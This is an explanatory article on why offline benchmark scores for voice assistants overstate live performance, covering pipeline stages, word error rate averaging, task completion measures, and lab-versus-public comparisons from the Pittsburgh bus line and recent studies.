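# Why benchmark scores for voice assistants overstate real-world performance

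## How voice assistants work and how they are scored

A voice assistant is a system that people use by speaking to it, such as a smart speaker or a clinic's automated phone line. Many assistants now also carry out requests, such as looking up records, moving appointments and placing orders. Researchers usually call these voice agents. Developers compare assistants mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test material with known right answers. Much of that material consists of recordings in which someone says a complete sentence clearly. Real callers phone from the street, answer in one word, stop halfway through a sentence and change their minds, so a system with an excellent benchmark score can still fail them often. This happens partly because of how the system gets from a caller's speech to a result, and partly because of what each score measures.

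### One request, from microphone to reply

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example in which a user asks an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. The assistant might be a cascade, a system with a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce, describes each part of such a system and the settings used.

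The user's device sends audio in 20-millisecond slices, and a small program called the voice activity detector checks the stream for speech. Some applications forward only the audio that the detector marks as speech, so a softly spoken "fifteen" can be lost before recognition begins. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) puts this loss at its own level in its classification of errors, separate from the recogniser's mistakes.

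The assistant next decides whether the user has finished speaking, a step called endpointing. The Salesforce system waits for 700 milliseconds of silence, and the sample settings in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* use 500. A shorter wait gives a quicker reply but makes the assistant more likely to treat a pause to check the label on the parcel as the end of the request. OpenAI also offers a mode that estimates from the words whether the speaker is done, and waits longer after a sentence that trails off. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the speech has stopped from whether there is enough evidence to act on it, which a plain silence rule treats as one question. If the user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the assistant places the order at the first gap, it orders fifty, even if it then transcribes the correction perfectly.

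The speech recogniser (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns sound into text. It produces partial transcripts, which it may revise, and then a final one. Qiu and colleagues pass only the final transcript to the language model. Noise can turn "fifteen" into "fifty" at this stage, and the transcript may also contain words that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucinations. Even a correct transcript leaves out tone of voice and overlapping speech, and unless another component keeps track of speakers, a bystander's "fifty" looks the same as the user's. Xu and colleagues describe how some older dialogue systems forwarded several candidate wordings with their probabilities. A plain transcript contains only one wording, so the language model receives "fifty" with no sign that "fifteen" was nearly as likely.

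The language model then uses the transcript, its instructions and the conversation so far to generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to other software. The tutorial's example is a hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that checks a doctor's availability and one that cancels an appointment. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model generates text for the user. Mistakes at this stage include calling the wrong tool, using the wrong date, or placing an order without checking that the address exists. Mistakes also stay in the conversation history, so a wrong house number remains part of the model's input on every later turn.

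Finally the synthesiser speaks the reply, usually sentence by sentence, so that the first sentence plays while the model is still generating the second. A reply such as "Sending it to fifty Oak Street" gives the user a chance to object, while "Done, it's on its way" does not. If the user interrupts to object (a barge-in), the system has to detect the interruption over its own voice. Qiu and colleagues turn the microphone signal down during the assistant's speech to suppress echo, which can also weaken a real interruption.

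### Models that take in speech directly

An audio-native model takes in and produces speech without an intermediate transcript. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) gives the usual case for this design: it shortens the delay, and it preserves information that text would lose. How much that information is worth depends on the task, and Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a way to say so exactly. Let A be the audio, T the recogniser's transcript of it and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is then

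ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

the part of that information which the transcript fails to carry over. For a factual question in a quiet room it is close to zero. For the detection of sarcasm it can be large. Billa's hypothesis is that where the surplus is close to zero, an audio-native model and a cascade with the same language model inside should give the same answers, down to the same wrong ones. Since T is the recogniser's output and not a perfect record, noise that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" can open up a surplus even on a simple delivery order.

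Audio-native models keep some of the cascade's weak points. Silence-based endpointing is on by default in OpenAI's speech-to-speech sessions, so the model can receive half a sentence just as a recogniser can. Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, can learn when to talk as part of generating speech, in which case timing errors occur inside the model. Details can also be lost when one model hands work to another system. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, another developer guide, describes GPT-Live, a model that conducts the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, and it tells developers to check that the user's intent survives the hand-over. Errors are also harder to trace than in a cascade. An engineer can open a cascade's log and find the word "fifty", but much of an integrated model's intermediate decision-making is hidden, as Xu and colleagues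 point out.

### Counting wrong words

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines the transcript up with a correct text, the reference, using the fewest possible edits, and counts three kinds of error: substituted words S, deleted words D and inserted words I. With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Insertions count as errors but don't increase N, so WER can exceed 100%. If the caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", the WER is 200%.

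Before scoring, researchers normalise both texts, usually by removing capitals and punctuation. They differ on other changes. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) treats a number in words and the same number in digits as equal. Mansoor and colleagues, who study dictation, count "seven" in place of "7" as an error because the user would have to fix it. WERs are comparable only if the texts were normalised in the same way.

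Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, which is a problem for an assistant that acts on the transcript. Li and Ray (2026) illustrate this in *mu-bench* with a four-word sentence about a cat, and the delivery order shows it too. "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" has seven words. A transcript with "the package" has one error, a WER of 14%, and the parcel still arrives. A transcript with "fifty" instead of "fifteen" also has a WER of 14%, but the parcel goes to the wrong address. The Spanish negotiation study scores sums of money separately because errors in those words can cost money.

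Combining many utterances into one figure creates another difficulty. Suppose a caller makes a 20-word request and then gives five one-word replies. The recogniser gets one word of the request and two of the replies wrong.

| What the caller says | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| "Tuesday" | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| "Fifteen" (transcript: "fifty") | 1 | 1 | 100% |
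| "No" (transcript: "now") | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| "Correct" | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All six, pooled | 25 | 3 | 12% |

The pooled WER is total errors divided by total words, here 3/25, or 12%. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) gives this as the standard definition. The alternative is to average the WERs of the individual utterances, which gives (5 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 100 + 0)/6, or about 34%. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) calls the first method micro-averaging, which weights words equally, and the second macro-averaging, which weights utterances equally. If all three errors fell in the long request, the pooled WER would still be 12%, but the mean per utterance would fall to 2.5%. A recogniser that gets every short reply right and one that gets two in five wrong can therefore have the same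 pooled WER. In a call made up largely of questions and short answers, errors in the short replies matter most, because each reply is a whole answer and has no other words around it from which to guess a missed one.

A few short replies can swing the mean per utterance. The WER of a one-word utterance is either 0 or at least 100%, as *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023) notes. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) warns that high rates on very short segments come partly from the small denominator and not from harder speech. Reporting short and long utterances separately avoids both problems. The sentence error rate, the share of utterances with any error, is 50% in the table. It is a blunter measure because it penalises one slip in twenty words as heavily as a wrong "no".

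### Counting finished tasks

Task completion is the share of conversations that end with the correct result, such as the right record in the database. It is the score closest to what a caller wants, but it is hard to define. Möller (2005), in *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services*, collected the measures that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was then considering for its official list, including seven labels for task success. The labels separate failures caused by the system from failures caused by the user, and they count it as a success when the user correctly learns that no solution exists. For assistants that can take actions, Ivry and colleagues distinguish task success from meeting the user's goal. If the assistant orders a delivery to number fifty, cancels it and orders again for number fifteen, the user's goal is met, but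 they don't count the task as a success because a wrong order went out.

Some measures give partial credit. *PARADISE*, a framework that Walker and colleagues published in 1997, describes a task as a set of values to collect and computes how far the collected values agree with the correct ones, P(A). It then corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, P(E):

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

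If agreement is 90% and guessing would reach 50%, κ is 0.8. This correction for chance is useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but κ does not measure whether the assistant completed a task, such as a delivery request that fails because only two of its three values are correct.

Suppose an order needs a name, a phone number and an address, and the assistant captures each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of calls, about 73%. With five values, the figure is 59%. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), a benchmark for collecting such values by voice, gives the same kind of reference line, which falls from 77% for one field to 59% for two and 46% for three. The errors may not be independent, however. On a bad phone line, all three values may go wrong in the same calls, and then fewer calls fail. With three values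 at 90% each, the share of fully correct calls is between 70%, if no two errors fall in the same call, and 90%, if the errors always occur together.

The same multiplication applies to the digits within a value. A recogniser that gets 99% of digits right, with independent errors, gets a ten-digit phone number right about 90% of the time. If a call needs three such values and nothing in the conversation catches the errors, a 1% digit error rate can therefore make more than a quarter of calls fail. Reading each value back to the caller can catch some errors. If this corrected half of the wrong values, each value would be right about 95% of the time, and all three would be right in about 86% of calls.

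### Why an offline score can be too high

An offline test runs a voice assistant on prepared inputs, with no real user trying to get something done. In live use, people use the assistant for their own purposes in their own surroundings. Sessions in which recruited participants carry out assigned tasks fall between the two. Offline tests are weak evidence of how well an assistant serves real users, although the researcher knows the right answers in advance. Live use is harder to score because, as Möller observes, judging success requires knowing exactly what the user wanted, and that information may exist only when an experimenter set the task.

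An offline score can exceed live performance because the input differs. Li and Ray list widely used speech collections, among them LibriSpeech and Common Voice, that consist of people reading aloud. Readers rarely hesitate or restart, and nobody interrupts them. Callers do all of this over a telephone channel with noise behind them. Researchers express the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the background, in decibels:

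SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the background. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Lower ratios make speech harder to recognize. Billa mixes the chatter of several speakers into test recordings at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. The ratio doesn't describe the kind of noise, and its average over a whole recording can be high even if a slamming door covers the most important word.

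Benchmarks can also differ from live use in how the audio is divided. Public benchmarks, as Mansoor and colleagues describe them, run complete audio files through each system. Each file is already cut to the start and end of the utterance, so the test skips speech detection and endpointing, two of the stages where the delivery order could lose its house number. A live system has to find those boundaries itself. It may send the recogniser "send a package to" and, a second later, "fifteen Oak Street" as a separate utterance, or it may miss the second part. The mix of utterances can differ too. A recogniser tested on long sentences can have a low pooled WER and still get many short replies wrong in live use.

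Finally, the outcome being scored can differ. WER scores only the transcript, and many other benchmarks score only a single answer or a single proposed tool call. Xu and colleagues distinguish the later steps, since an assistant can choose a tool without running it, run it without changing the record, or change the record without doing what the user wanted. A test that scores only one of these steps misses the failures that come after it and the way errors compound across values and turns. OpenAI advises developers of a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and also check that the correct appointment was saved.

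The offline score will not necessarily be the higher one. A test at 0 dB may be harsher than most phone calls. An assistant can recover from a recognition error by asking "fifteen or fifty?", which makes the call only slightly longer, and many of the errors that WER counts do no harm, so a system with a mediocre WER may still complete most of its tasks. The two kinds of score are also hard to compare because they are often in different units. Reading a 5% WER as 95% accuracy and setting it against an 80% call completion rate does not give a meaningful 15-point gap, since WER is measured over words and completion over conversations. Because a benchmark of read sentences differs from live calls in input, unit and outcome, a developer cannot tell from the size of the gap alone which of the three to fix.

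## The same systems tested in the lab and with real callers

Researchers can remove two of these differences, unit and outcome, by testing the same system first with recruited callers and then with the public. Both groups hold whole conversations, and the researchers count the same result for each, such as whether the caller got the right bus time. The callers, their surroundings and their reasons for calling still differ. The comparison also doesn't measure how much performance drops between tests on recordings and tests in the lab.

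The same system is rarely tested both in the lab and with real callers, because a public service has to be willing to put a research system on its phone line. Most of the evidence comes from the bus information line in Pittsburgh between 2005 and 2010. Speech recognisers were much worse then, so the figures are a limited guide to current assistants.

Developers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Pittsburgh system, Let's Go, to study how speech systems could better serve elderly people and non-native speakers. In autumn 2004, managers at the local transport authority phoned the experimental version and decided that it could help passengers when no staff were answering the phones. It opened to the public in March 2005. Callers give a departure stop, a destination, a travel time and, if they wish, a route number, and the system looks up the bus.

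### The first three weeks in public

For *Let's go public!* (2005), Raux, Langner and colleagues transcribed by hand the first three weeks of calls, 614 of which contained speech meant for the system. The word error rate (WER) was 68%. In an earlier, more controlled test, the same recognition engine with the same acoustic models (the part that matches sounds to units of speech) had a WER of 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers. Background noise and callers talking to someone beside them caused some of the increase. When the researchers left out the turns with no speech meant for the system, the WER was still 60%.

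The two tests are not strictly comparable because the team redesigned the dialogue between them. The earlier version let callers phrase their request freely. The public version asked for one item at a time and had the caller confirm each one, which was slower but gave the system more chances to catch a mistake. The new questions also needed new language models, which estimate the words a caller is likely to say. No real calls existed to train them on, so the team generated artificial sentences from templates. A poor match between those sentences and real speech could have raised the WER by itself. It is also unclear how many callers were non-native speakers, so the lab baseline is a range. Even if all of them were, the 60% WER for real callers would be 17 points above the lab figure for non-native speakers.

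Task success at launch was only 43.3%. Two of the researchers judged from recordings and transcripts whether the system had understood and answered each caller's need, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75. They counted every call that gave no information as a failure, though a caller may have hung up because the bus had come. Some callers also hung up after a run of errors and immediately phoned again, which spread one request over several calls and lowered the success rate per call. The study contains no lab figure for task success, so we can't tell how far performance fell from the lab to real callers.

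### One version, two groups of callers

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, avoided the redesign problem by giving both groups the same version of Let's Go. They recruited 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh, who came to the lab, practised for two minutes and phoned from a landline to ask about three assigned trips. They described the trips with maps and pictures to avoid suggesting particular words. For the public group, they used 200 calls made over four days. The lab setup followed common practice. In the 15 earlier studies they reviewed, most participants were students or colleagues in a quiet room, and only two studies had people call from outside the lab.

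Ai and colleagues had 102 lab dialogues after removing calls in which a participant attempted several tasks at once. The completion rate was 80.7% in the lab and 67% with the public, a gap of about 14 points. If every call were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would run from roughly 4 to 24 points. Each lab participant made about three calls, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

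The completion measure was generous. A program counted a call as complete if the system collected enough information to query the database and then reported a result, even if it had misheard the destination and read out the wrong bus. The 67% therefore can't be read as an improvement on the 43.3% from 2005, which came from human judges. One of the lab group's three trips also required a change of buses, which the system could not handle explicitly, so the gap between lab and real callers may have been wider on trips without a change.

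Speech recognition seemed equally good in both groups. Ai and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the system rejected a turn or in the recogniser's average confidence. But both measures depend on the recogniser's own output, and a recogniser can be confident when it is wrong. The researchers warned against drawing a conclusion before they had manual transcripts. Three years later, a larger comparison on the same bus line included manual transcripts.

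### Three systems, two rankings

In 2010 the bus line became the shared task of a research competition. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues) reports results for four systems, each from a different team. In the control test, speech researchers from the participating sites phoned each system twice, working from a set of eight pictured scenarios. Three systems then took real calls for 14 days each, in two-day periods over July and August, with weekdays and weekends shared equally among them. The organisers left out SYS2, built by one graduate student, which had connection problems and completed fewer tasks.

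Human labellers decided whether each call had succeeded. They accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk of the right one and a time within an hour of the request, or a correct statement that no bus was available. Calls that gave no information counted as failures, and live calls in which the caller never spoke were excluded.

| | SYS1 | SYS3 | SYS4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, control test | 91 | 75 | 83 |
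| Calls, live | 633 | 430 | 670 |
| WER, control test | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| WER, live | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Words per turn, control test | 2.87 | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| Words per turn, live | 2.15 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| Task completion, control test (standard error) | 64.9% (5.0) | 89.4% (3.6) | 74.6% (4.8) |
| Task completion, live (standard error) | 60.3% (1.9) | 64.6% (2.3) | 71.9% (1.7) |

Every system had a higher WER, shorter user turns and lower task completion with real callers, but the falls in completion varied widely and two of them could be due to chance. The standard error describes how much a percentage would vary between samples of the same size. For a difference between two independent percentages, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For SYS3 this gives √(3.6² + 2.3²), or 4.3 points, and the fall of 24.8 points is nearly six times as large. SYS1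 fell by 4.6 points with a standard error of 5.3, and SYS4 by 2.7 points with a standard error of 5.1, so neither fall is clearly different from zero. Each system had fewer than a hundred control calls, which is too few to rule out a real loss of ten points for SYS1 or SYS4.

The calls fall into three groups: those that gave a schedule, those that ended with a statement that no bus was available, and those that gave no information. Completion is the share of correct schedules plus the share of correct "no bus" statements. For SYS3 in the control test, 84.0% of calls gave a schedule, of which 88.9% were correct, and 14.7% ended with a "no bus" statement, all of them correct:

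0.840 × 0.889 + 0.147 × 1.000 = 0.894.

With real callers, the same sum is

0.560 × 0.938 + 0.300 × 0.403 = 0.646.

| How SYS3's calls ended | Control test | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Correct schedule | 74.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct statement that no bus was available | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| Wrong schedule | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| Wrong statement that no bus was available | 0% | 17.9% |
| No information | 1.3% | 14.0% |

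With real callers, SYS3 gave fewer schedules than in the control test, but a larger share of them were correct. Its performance fell because some callers got no information and others were wrongly told that there was no bus. A misrecognised stop or route could cause these false "no bus" answers, though Black and colleagues don't break them down by cause. No control call to SYS3 ended this way, so a developer who had only the control test would not have known to work on the problem.

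The ranking also changed. SYS3 came first in the control test, followed by SYS4 and then SYS1, but SYS4 came first with real callers. SYS3 led SYS4 by 14.8 points in the control test and trailed it by 7.3 points live. Both differences are about two and a half times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. SYS3's live lead over SYS1, 4.3 points, is too small to be sure of. A team using the control test to choose a system for the public would have picked SYS3 and served callers worse than with SYS4.

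Black and colleagues attribute much of the live variation in completion to WER. Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) had earlier found on the same line, in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, that task success correlates strongly with recognition accuracy, although turn-taking also matters. SYS3 and SYS4 had almost the same WER in the control test, but with real callers SYS3's was about seven points higher, probably because of the dialogue design. SYS4 always asked for one item at a time, which narrows what a caller is likely to say. SYS3 was less directive, used the fewest confirmations and had the shortest calls. The researchers in the control test may have spoken in much the same way whatever the prompt was, so that good prompts helped little until the public called.

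### How real callers differ

In the 2010 competition, user turns were between 19% and 28% shorter in the live test than in the lab, depending on the system. Their length also varied less. For SYS1, the standard deviation fell from 2.84 words to 1.03, so long replies were much rarer. Ai and colleagues also found that real callers spoke in shorter utterances. Most members of the public answered "What can I do for you?" with a route number, while lab callers often gave a place. Many real callers already knew their bus and wanted to know when it would come, a request that the lab callers' assigned trips from one place to another made unlikely. A recogniser tuned or scored on the lab recordings would have had too few examples of real callers' most common opening.

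Real callers are also less patient. Calls to all three competition systems were shorter in the live test, by 16 seconds for SYS3 and 44 seconds for SYS1. The share of calls that ended without any information rose from 3.3% to 18.5% for SYS1 and from 1.3% to 14.0% for SYS3. In the 2007 comparison, the public interrupted the system, asked for help and used the phone keys more often. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) found similarly large differences between tests of another bus timetable system and 30 months of real use. The rate of explicit requests to quit was 65% in the tests and 3% in real use, presumably because most people just hang up once they have what they want or have given up. Callers also behaved differently in the first period of real use than they did later.

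Impatience and bad recognition are hard to separate, since callers give up more often when the system keeps misunderstanding them. Raux and colleagues found signs of frustration, such as sighs and swearing, in 31% of the dialogues they checked for it. After a turn that the system had failed to understand, callers who were frustrated, loud or over-articulating were more likely to meet another error. Raux and colleagues note that this behaviour could be either a cause or a result of the errors. After such a failure, roughly equal numbers of callers repeated themselves, rephrased the request or said something new, and those who said something new ran into the fewest further errors. A test on separate recorded utterances has no second attempts, so it can't measure how one error leads to the next.

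Real callers also often phone from noisier places than a lab. Some of the 2005 callers were in quiet rooms, but others phoned from the street or from rooms with crying babies and loud televisions. Background noise caused so many errors that the system's first response to a failed turn was to recommend moving somewhere quieter. In the 2007 study, 20% of the public's first turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% in the lab. Speech detection had let these turns through to the recogniser, and benchmarks that use ready-cut audio files skip that stage. Members of the public also spoke more slowly than the lab callers. Ai and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were distracted by the street or worried about missing a bus.

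The 2010 control test may have been harder than real use in one respect, because most of its callers did not know Pittsburgh. They were reading unfamiliar stop names from a screen and were poorly placed to notice when the system confirmed the wrong one. This may explain why, for all three systems, the schedules given were right more often for the public than for the control callers (86.8% against 66.7% for SYS1). The labelling could also have contributed, because the labellers knew what the control callers had been asked to find but had to infer what the public wanted. If unfamiliarity did lower the control scores, the small falls for SYS1 and SYS4 understate the effect of real-world conditions.

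### Which findings depend on the old recognisers

The absolute error rates from the older tests are out of date. On telephone-format recordings, *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* reports WERs of 6.0% and 4.9% for two cascades and 1.5% for GPT-Live, far below even the 17% for native speakers in the controlled test before 2005. These are lab figures, from lines that one of the researchers recorded with a headset microphone and a program played to the systems. The study reports no error rates from live calls for comparison. Error rates were higher on sums of money, the equivalent of stops and times on a bus line, at about 13% in both cascades and 2.9% in GPT-Live.

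Whether a modern system could deteriorate as sharply as SYS3 did is harder to tell. SYS3's WER rose by 14.6 points, or about half its lab value. If noise and short replies raise errors in proportion, a system with a WER of 5% in the lab would have less than 8% in live use, and callers might hardly notice. If they add a fixed amount, the same system would end up near 20%. The Pittsburgh data can't show which is right, because all the systems in the competition started with a high error rate.

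Several findings about callers don't depend on the recogniser. People will still phone from the street, hang up when the bus arrives and ask about routes that the system doesn't cover. The length of their replies may depend on it, since callers might speak more freely to an assistant that rarely misunderstands them. Reply length may also depend on how directive the system is, as SYS4, the most directive of the three systems that went live, got the shortest turns in both tests. Speaking over the assistant still causes trouble in current systems. In the Spanish tests, an "ok" spoken over the assistant led it to register an agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one cascade and 2 of 15 with the other, both on default settings. GPT-Live made no such mistake in its 15 calls.

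### Recent comparisons

The closest recent studies compare offline scores with live conversations, but they use paid participants. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) scored 18 audio systems on 40 offline tasks. They then had 776 people each hold a ten-minute spoken conversation with one of seven of the systems and rate it afterwards. Some participants chatted freely, while others had goals such as booking a flight. The correlation between offline score and average satisfaction was 0.85, so the benchmark did help predict satisfaction. With only seven systems, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, and without the weakest system the correlation drops to 0.72. The middle of the ranking also changed. A cascade built around GPT-4o-mini ranked fifth on the benchmark and third with users, while Qwen3-Omni fell from a tie for second place to fourth.

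Among dissatisfied participants in these conversations, only 8.7% mentioned poor speech recognition, while 42.8% mentioned robotic speech. Gan and colleagues take this as confirmation that speech recognition is largely solved. That may be true for their participants, who were native English speakers from the United States and took part online, but these figures are weak evidence about someone phoning from a bus stop. The Pittsburgh studies also give a reason to doubt that paid participants can stand in for such callers.

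An earlier study found much less agreement. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, collected 7,500 votes from 484 paid participants, who spoke a request and chose between the text replies of two anonymous systems. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of six systems with scores on 20 offline datasets. Even the dataset that matched the users' ranking most closely had a Kendall's τ of only 0.33, which means that the two rankings ordered ten of the 15 pairs of systems alike and five in opposite ways. Users liked a cascade of the Whisper recogniser and a small Llama model best, although on every type of offline task some audio-native model beat it. The setup explains part of the gap, because users largely judged the writing in single-turn text replies and most requests didn't depend on tone of voice.

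Comparisons that involve real users of a deployed system usually cover only one component or use different measures in the lab and in deployment. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) tests a method for repairing recognition errors, first offline and then in a live assistant for recipes and home improvement. It reports precision and recall for the offline tests but user ratings from 1 to 5 for the live assistant, so the results don't show how much of the offline performance carried over. The team was also releasing other new features at the same time, which could have affected the ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by replacing a simulated user with people and keeping the assistant, tasks and scoring the same, but its conversations are in text.

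*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) uses the same measure to test how well models detect frustration in acted speech and in calls to a clinic's deployed voice agent. The models did worse on the clinic calls. To check whether telephone sound caused the drop, the researchers degraded 90 of the acted turns to telephone quality and ran the models again. The effect was small, and it helped some models and hurt others, so line quality doesn't explain the drop. The difference between actors and patients remains a plausible cause, but the clinical data come from only six calls, and accuracy varied more from call to call than between the conditions the researchers were comparing.

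## Recognition errors and task success in logged calls

Companies that run voice assistants usually log each call's audio, the recogniser's transcript and the actions the system took. These logs hold enough calls to check whether calls with more recognition errors fail more often, as they should if the errors cause failure. On calls to the Pittsburgh bus line, success fell almost linearly as errors rose. In *Is word error rate just a vanity metric?*, a 2026 podcast from PolyAI, which sells voice assistants for customer service, two of the company's staff report that success on its calls hardly fell as errors rose.

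### Errors and failures on the bus line

For their 2006 study, Raux and colleagues transcribed 586 dialogues from March 2005, the service's first month, and judged by hand whether each had succeeded. They calculated each call's word error rate (WER) as the mean across its turns, and the average was 64.3%. Among calls with a WER above 10%, success fell almost linearly as WER rose, with an R² of 0.97. They had too few calls below 10% to tell whether the same trend held there.

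R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, and here it describes groups of calls with similar WERs. The success of a single call is much less predictable. If success fell in a straight line from 90% at a WER of 10% to zero at 100%, with calls spread evenly across that range, the R² across groups would be 1, but WER would account for only about 27% of the variation in whether individual calls succeeded.

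Some of the remaining variation came from turn-taking. The team listened to 102 whole calls and found at least one turn-taking failure in 85% of them, averaging 3.8 per call. In 52% of calls the system stopped talking because it mistook a noise or a backchannel, such as "mm-hmm", for an interruption. In 47% it failed to take its turn, often because background noise hid the end of the caller's speech. Turn-taking was the main cause of breakdown in about 10% of calls, or a fifth of all failed calls. That is only about ten calls, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 17%. Recognition and turn-taking are also hard to separate, because cutting a caller off can cause a misrecognition that raises the WER.

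The linear relationship doesn't establish that recognition errors caused the failures, since street noise can cause both. Raux and colleagues came closer to a causal test in August and September 2005, when they ran three versions of the system that differed only in how the call began.

| Opening prompt | Calls | First utterance not understood | Calls completed | Turns per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
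| "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?" | 1,063 | 32.2% | 54.9% | 17.9 |
| "What bus information are you looking for?" | 1,006 | 28.9% | 52.4% | 17.5 |
| "What can I do for you?" | 999 | 52.9% | 51.5% | 18.2 |

Callers gave longer answers to "What can I do for you?", and the system got nothing usable from more than half of those answers. Task completion was only 3.4 points lower than with the most closed prompt, though with about 1,000 calls per version, the true effect could be anything from a one-point gain to an eight-point loss. The system, built long before language models, always switched to the closed question after two failures, so most callers recovered from errors at the start of the call after losing a turn or two.

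In early 2006, after the system failed to understand a caller, it understood the next utterance correctly only 19.8% of the time. The team shortened the error messages, dropped the opening "Sorry, I didn't catch that", which callers tended to interrupt, and added specific advice such as speaking louder. The rate rose to 24.1%.

The completion figures come from the same kind of generous automatic count as in the 2007 comparison. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 79% of the calls counted as completed had succeeded. If the open prompt had led to more wrong bus times, the completion figures would not have shown it.

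### Using context to correct the recogniser

A system can also try to correct errors itself, by weighing what it heard against what callers usually want. Williams, in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, analysed 742 calls to AT&T's version of the bus line, which had the highest completion rate with real callers in the 2010 competition. Instead of trusting the recogniser's top guess, the system kept a probability for every possible answer and updated it after each utterance:

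b′(s) = k · Σ_u P_asr(u) · P_act(u | s, a) · b(s).

Here b(s) is the system's current belief that the caller wants s, such as a particular route. P_asr(u) is the recogniser's confidence that the caller said u, and P_act(u | s, a) is the probability that someone who wants s would say u after the system's question a. The constant k makes the beliefs add up to one. Before the caller speaks, b(s) is a prior, an estimate of how popular each answer is. In one logged call, the caller asked for route 54C and the recogniser ranked 84C first, but 54C had a much higher prior and ended up with the higher belief.

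Laboratory studies had found that this kind of tracking made systems more robust to recognition errors. In public use, the tracking helped with two questions and hurt with the other two.

| Question | Answers | Recogniser's top guess correct | Tracked belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Stop | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |

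Over all 4,085 answers, the number correct fell from 2,299 to 2,247. Williams had based the priors on the number of bus stops that each answer covered. These priors matched callers' requests fairly well for routes, where they added 3.7 points of accuracy, but they were almost uninformative for stops. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and "airport" only one, so the system treated the airport as an unlikely request, although it was a popular one. Some of the other losses came from programming errors, including one in the confidence scores that especially reduced accuracy on times. For dates, much of the gain came from combining two attempts at the same answer, so that the system could still choose a date that was low on both of the recogniser's lists.

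The language model in a current assistant also uses context to interpret a doubtful transcript, though without an explicit table of priors. It could presumably fail in the same way, by replacing a correctly recognized but unusual answer with a common one. In the AT&T system, such corrections made some individual answers worse, but the service as a whole still did well because it asked for one item at a time and callers could try again.

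### PolyAI's flat line

Oliver Shoulson, who leads agent design and engineering at PolyAI, analysed about a month of calls from high-volume customer lines, covering some 25,000 calls and more than 100,000 user turns. To produce a reference transcript, he gave two audio language models from different vendors the whole conversation as context and kept the text where their outputs matched. Where the live transcript differed from the reference, another language model graded the error as benign, semantic or critical. Benign errors included dropped filler words. Semantic errors changed the meaning, but it was still possible to work out or ask what the caller meant. Critical errors changed a value, such as one digit of a phone number.

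The overall word error rate was 6.4% in English and 8.8% in Spanish. About half of the errors were critical and about 28% were benign, or up to 42% if all the ungraded errors were benign. Calls with more semantic and critical errors got lower scores on the company's automatic rating of conversation quality and went to a human agent more often, but the task success rating stayed "amazingly flat", in Shoulson's words. He concludes that language models recover from mishearings by asking again, so callers need extra turns.

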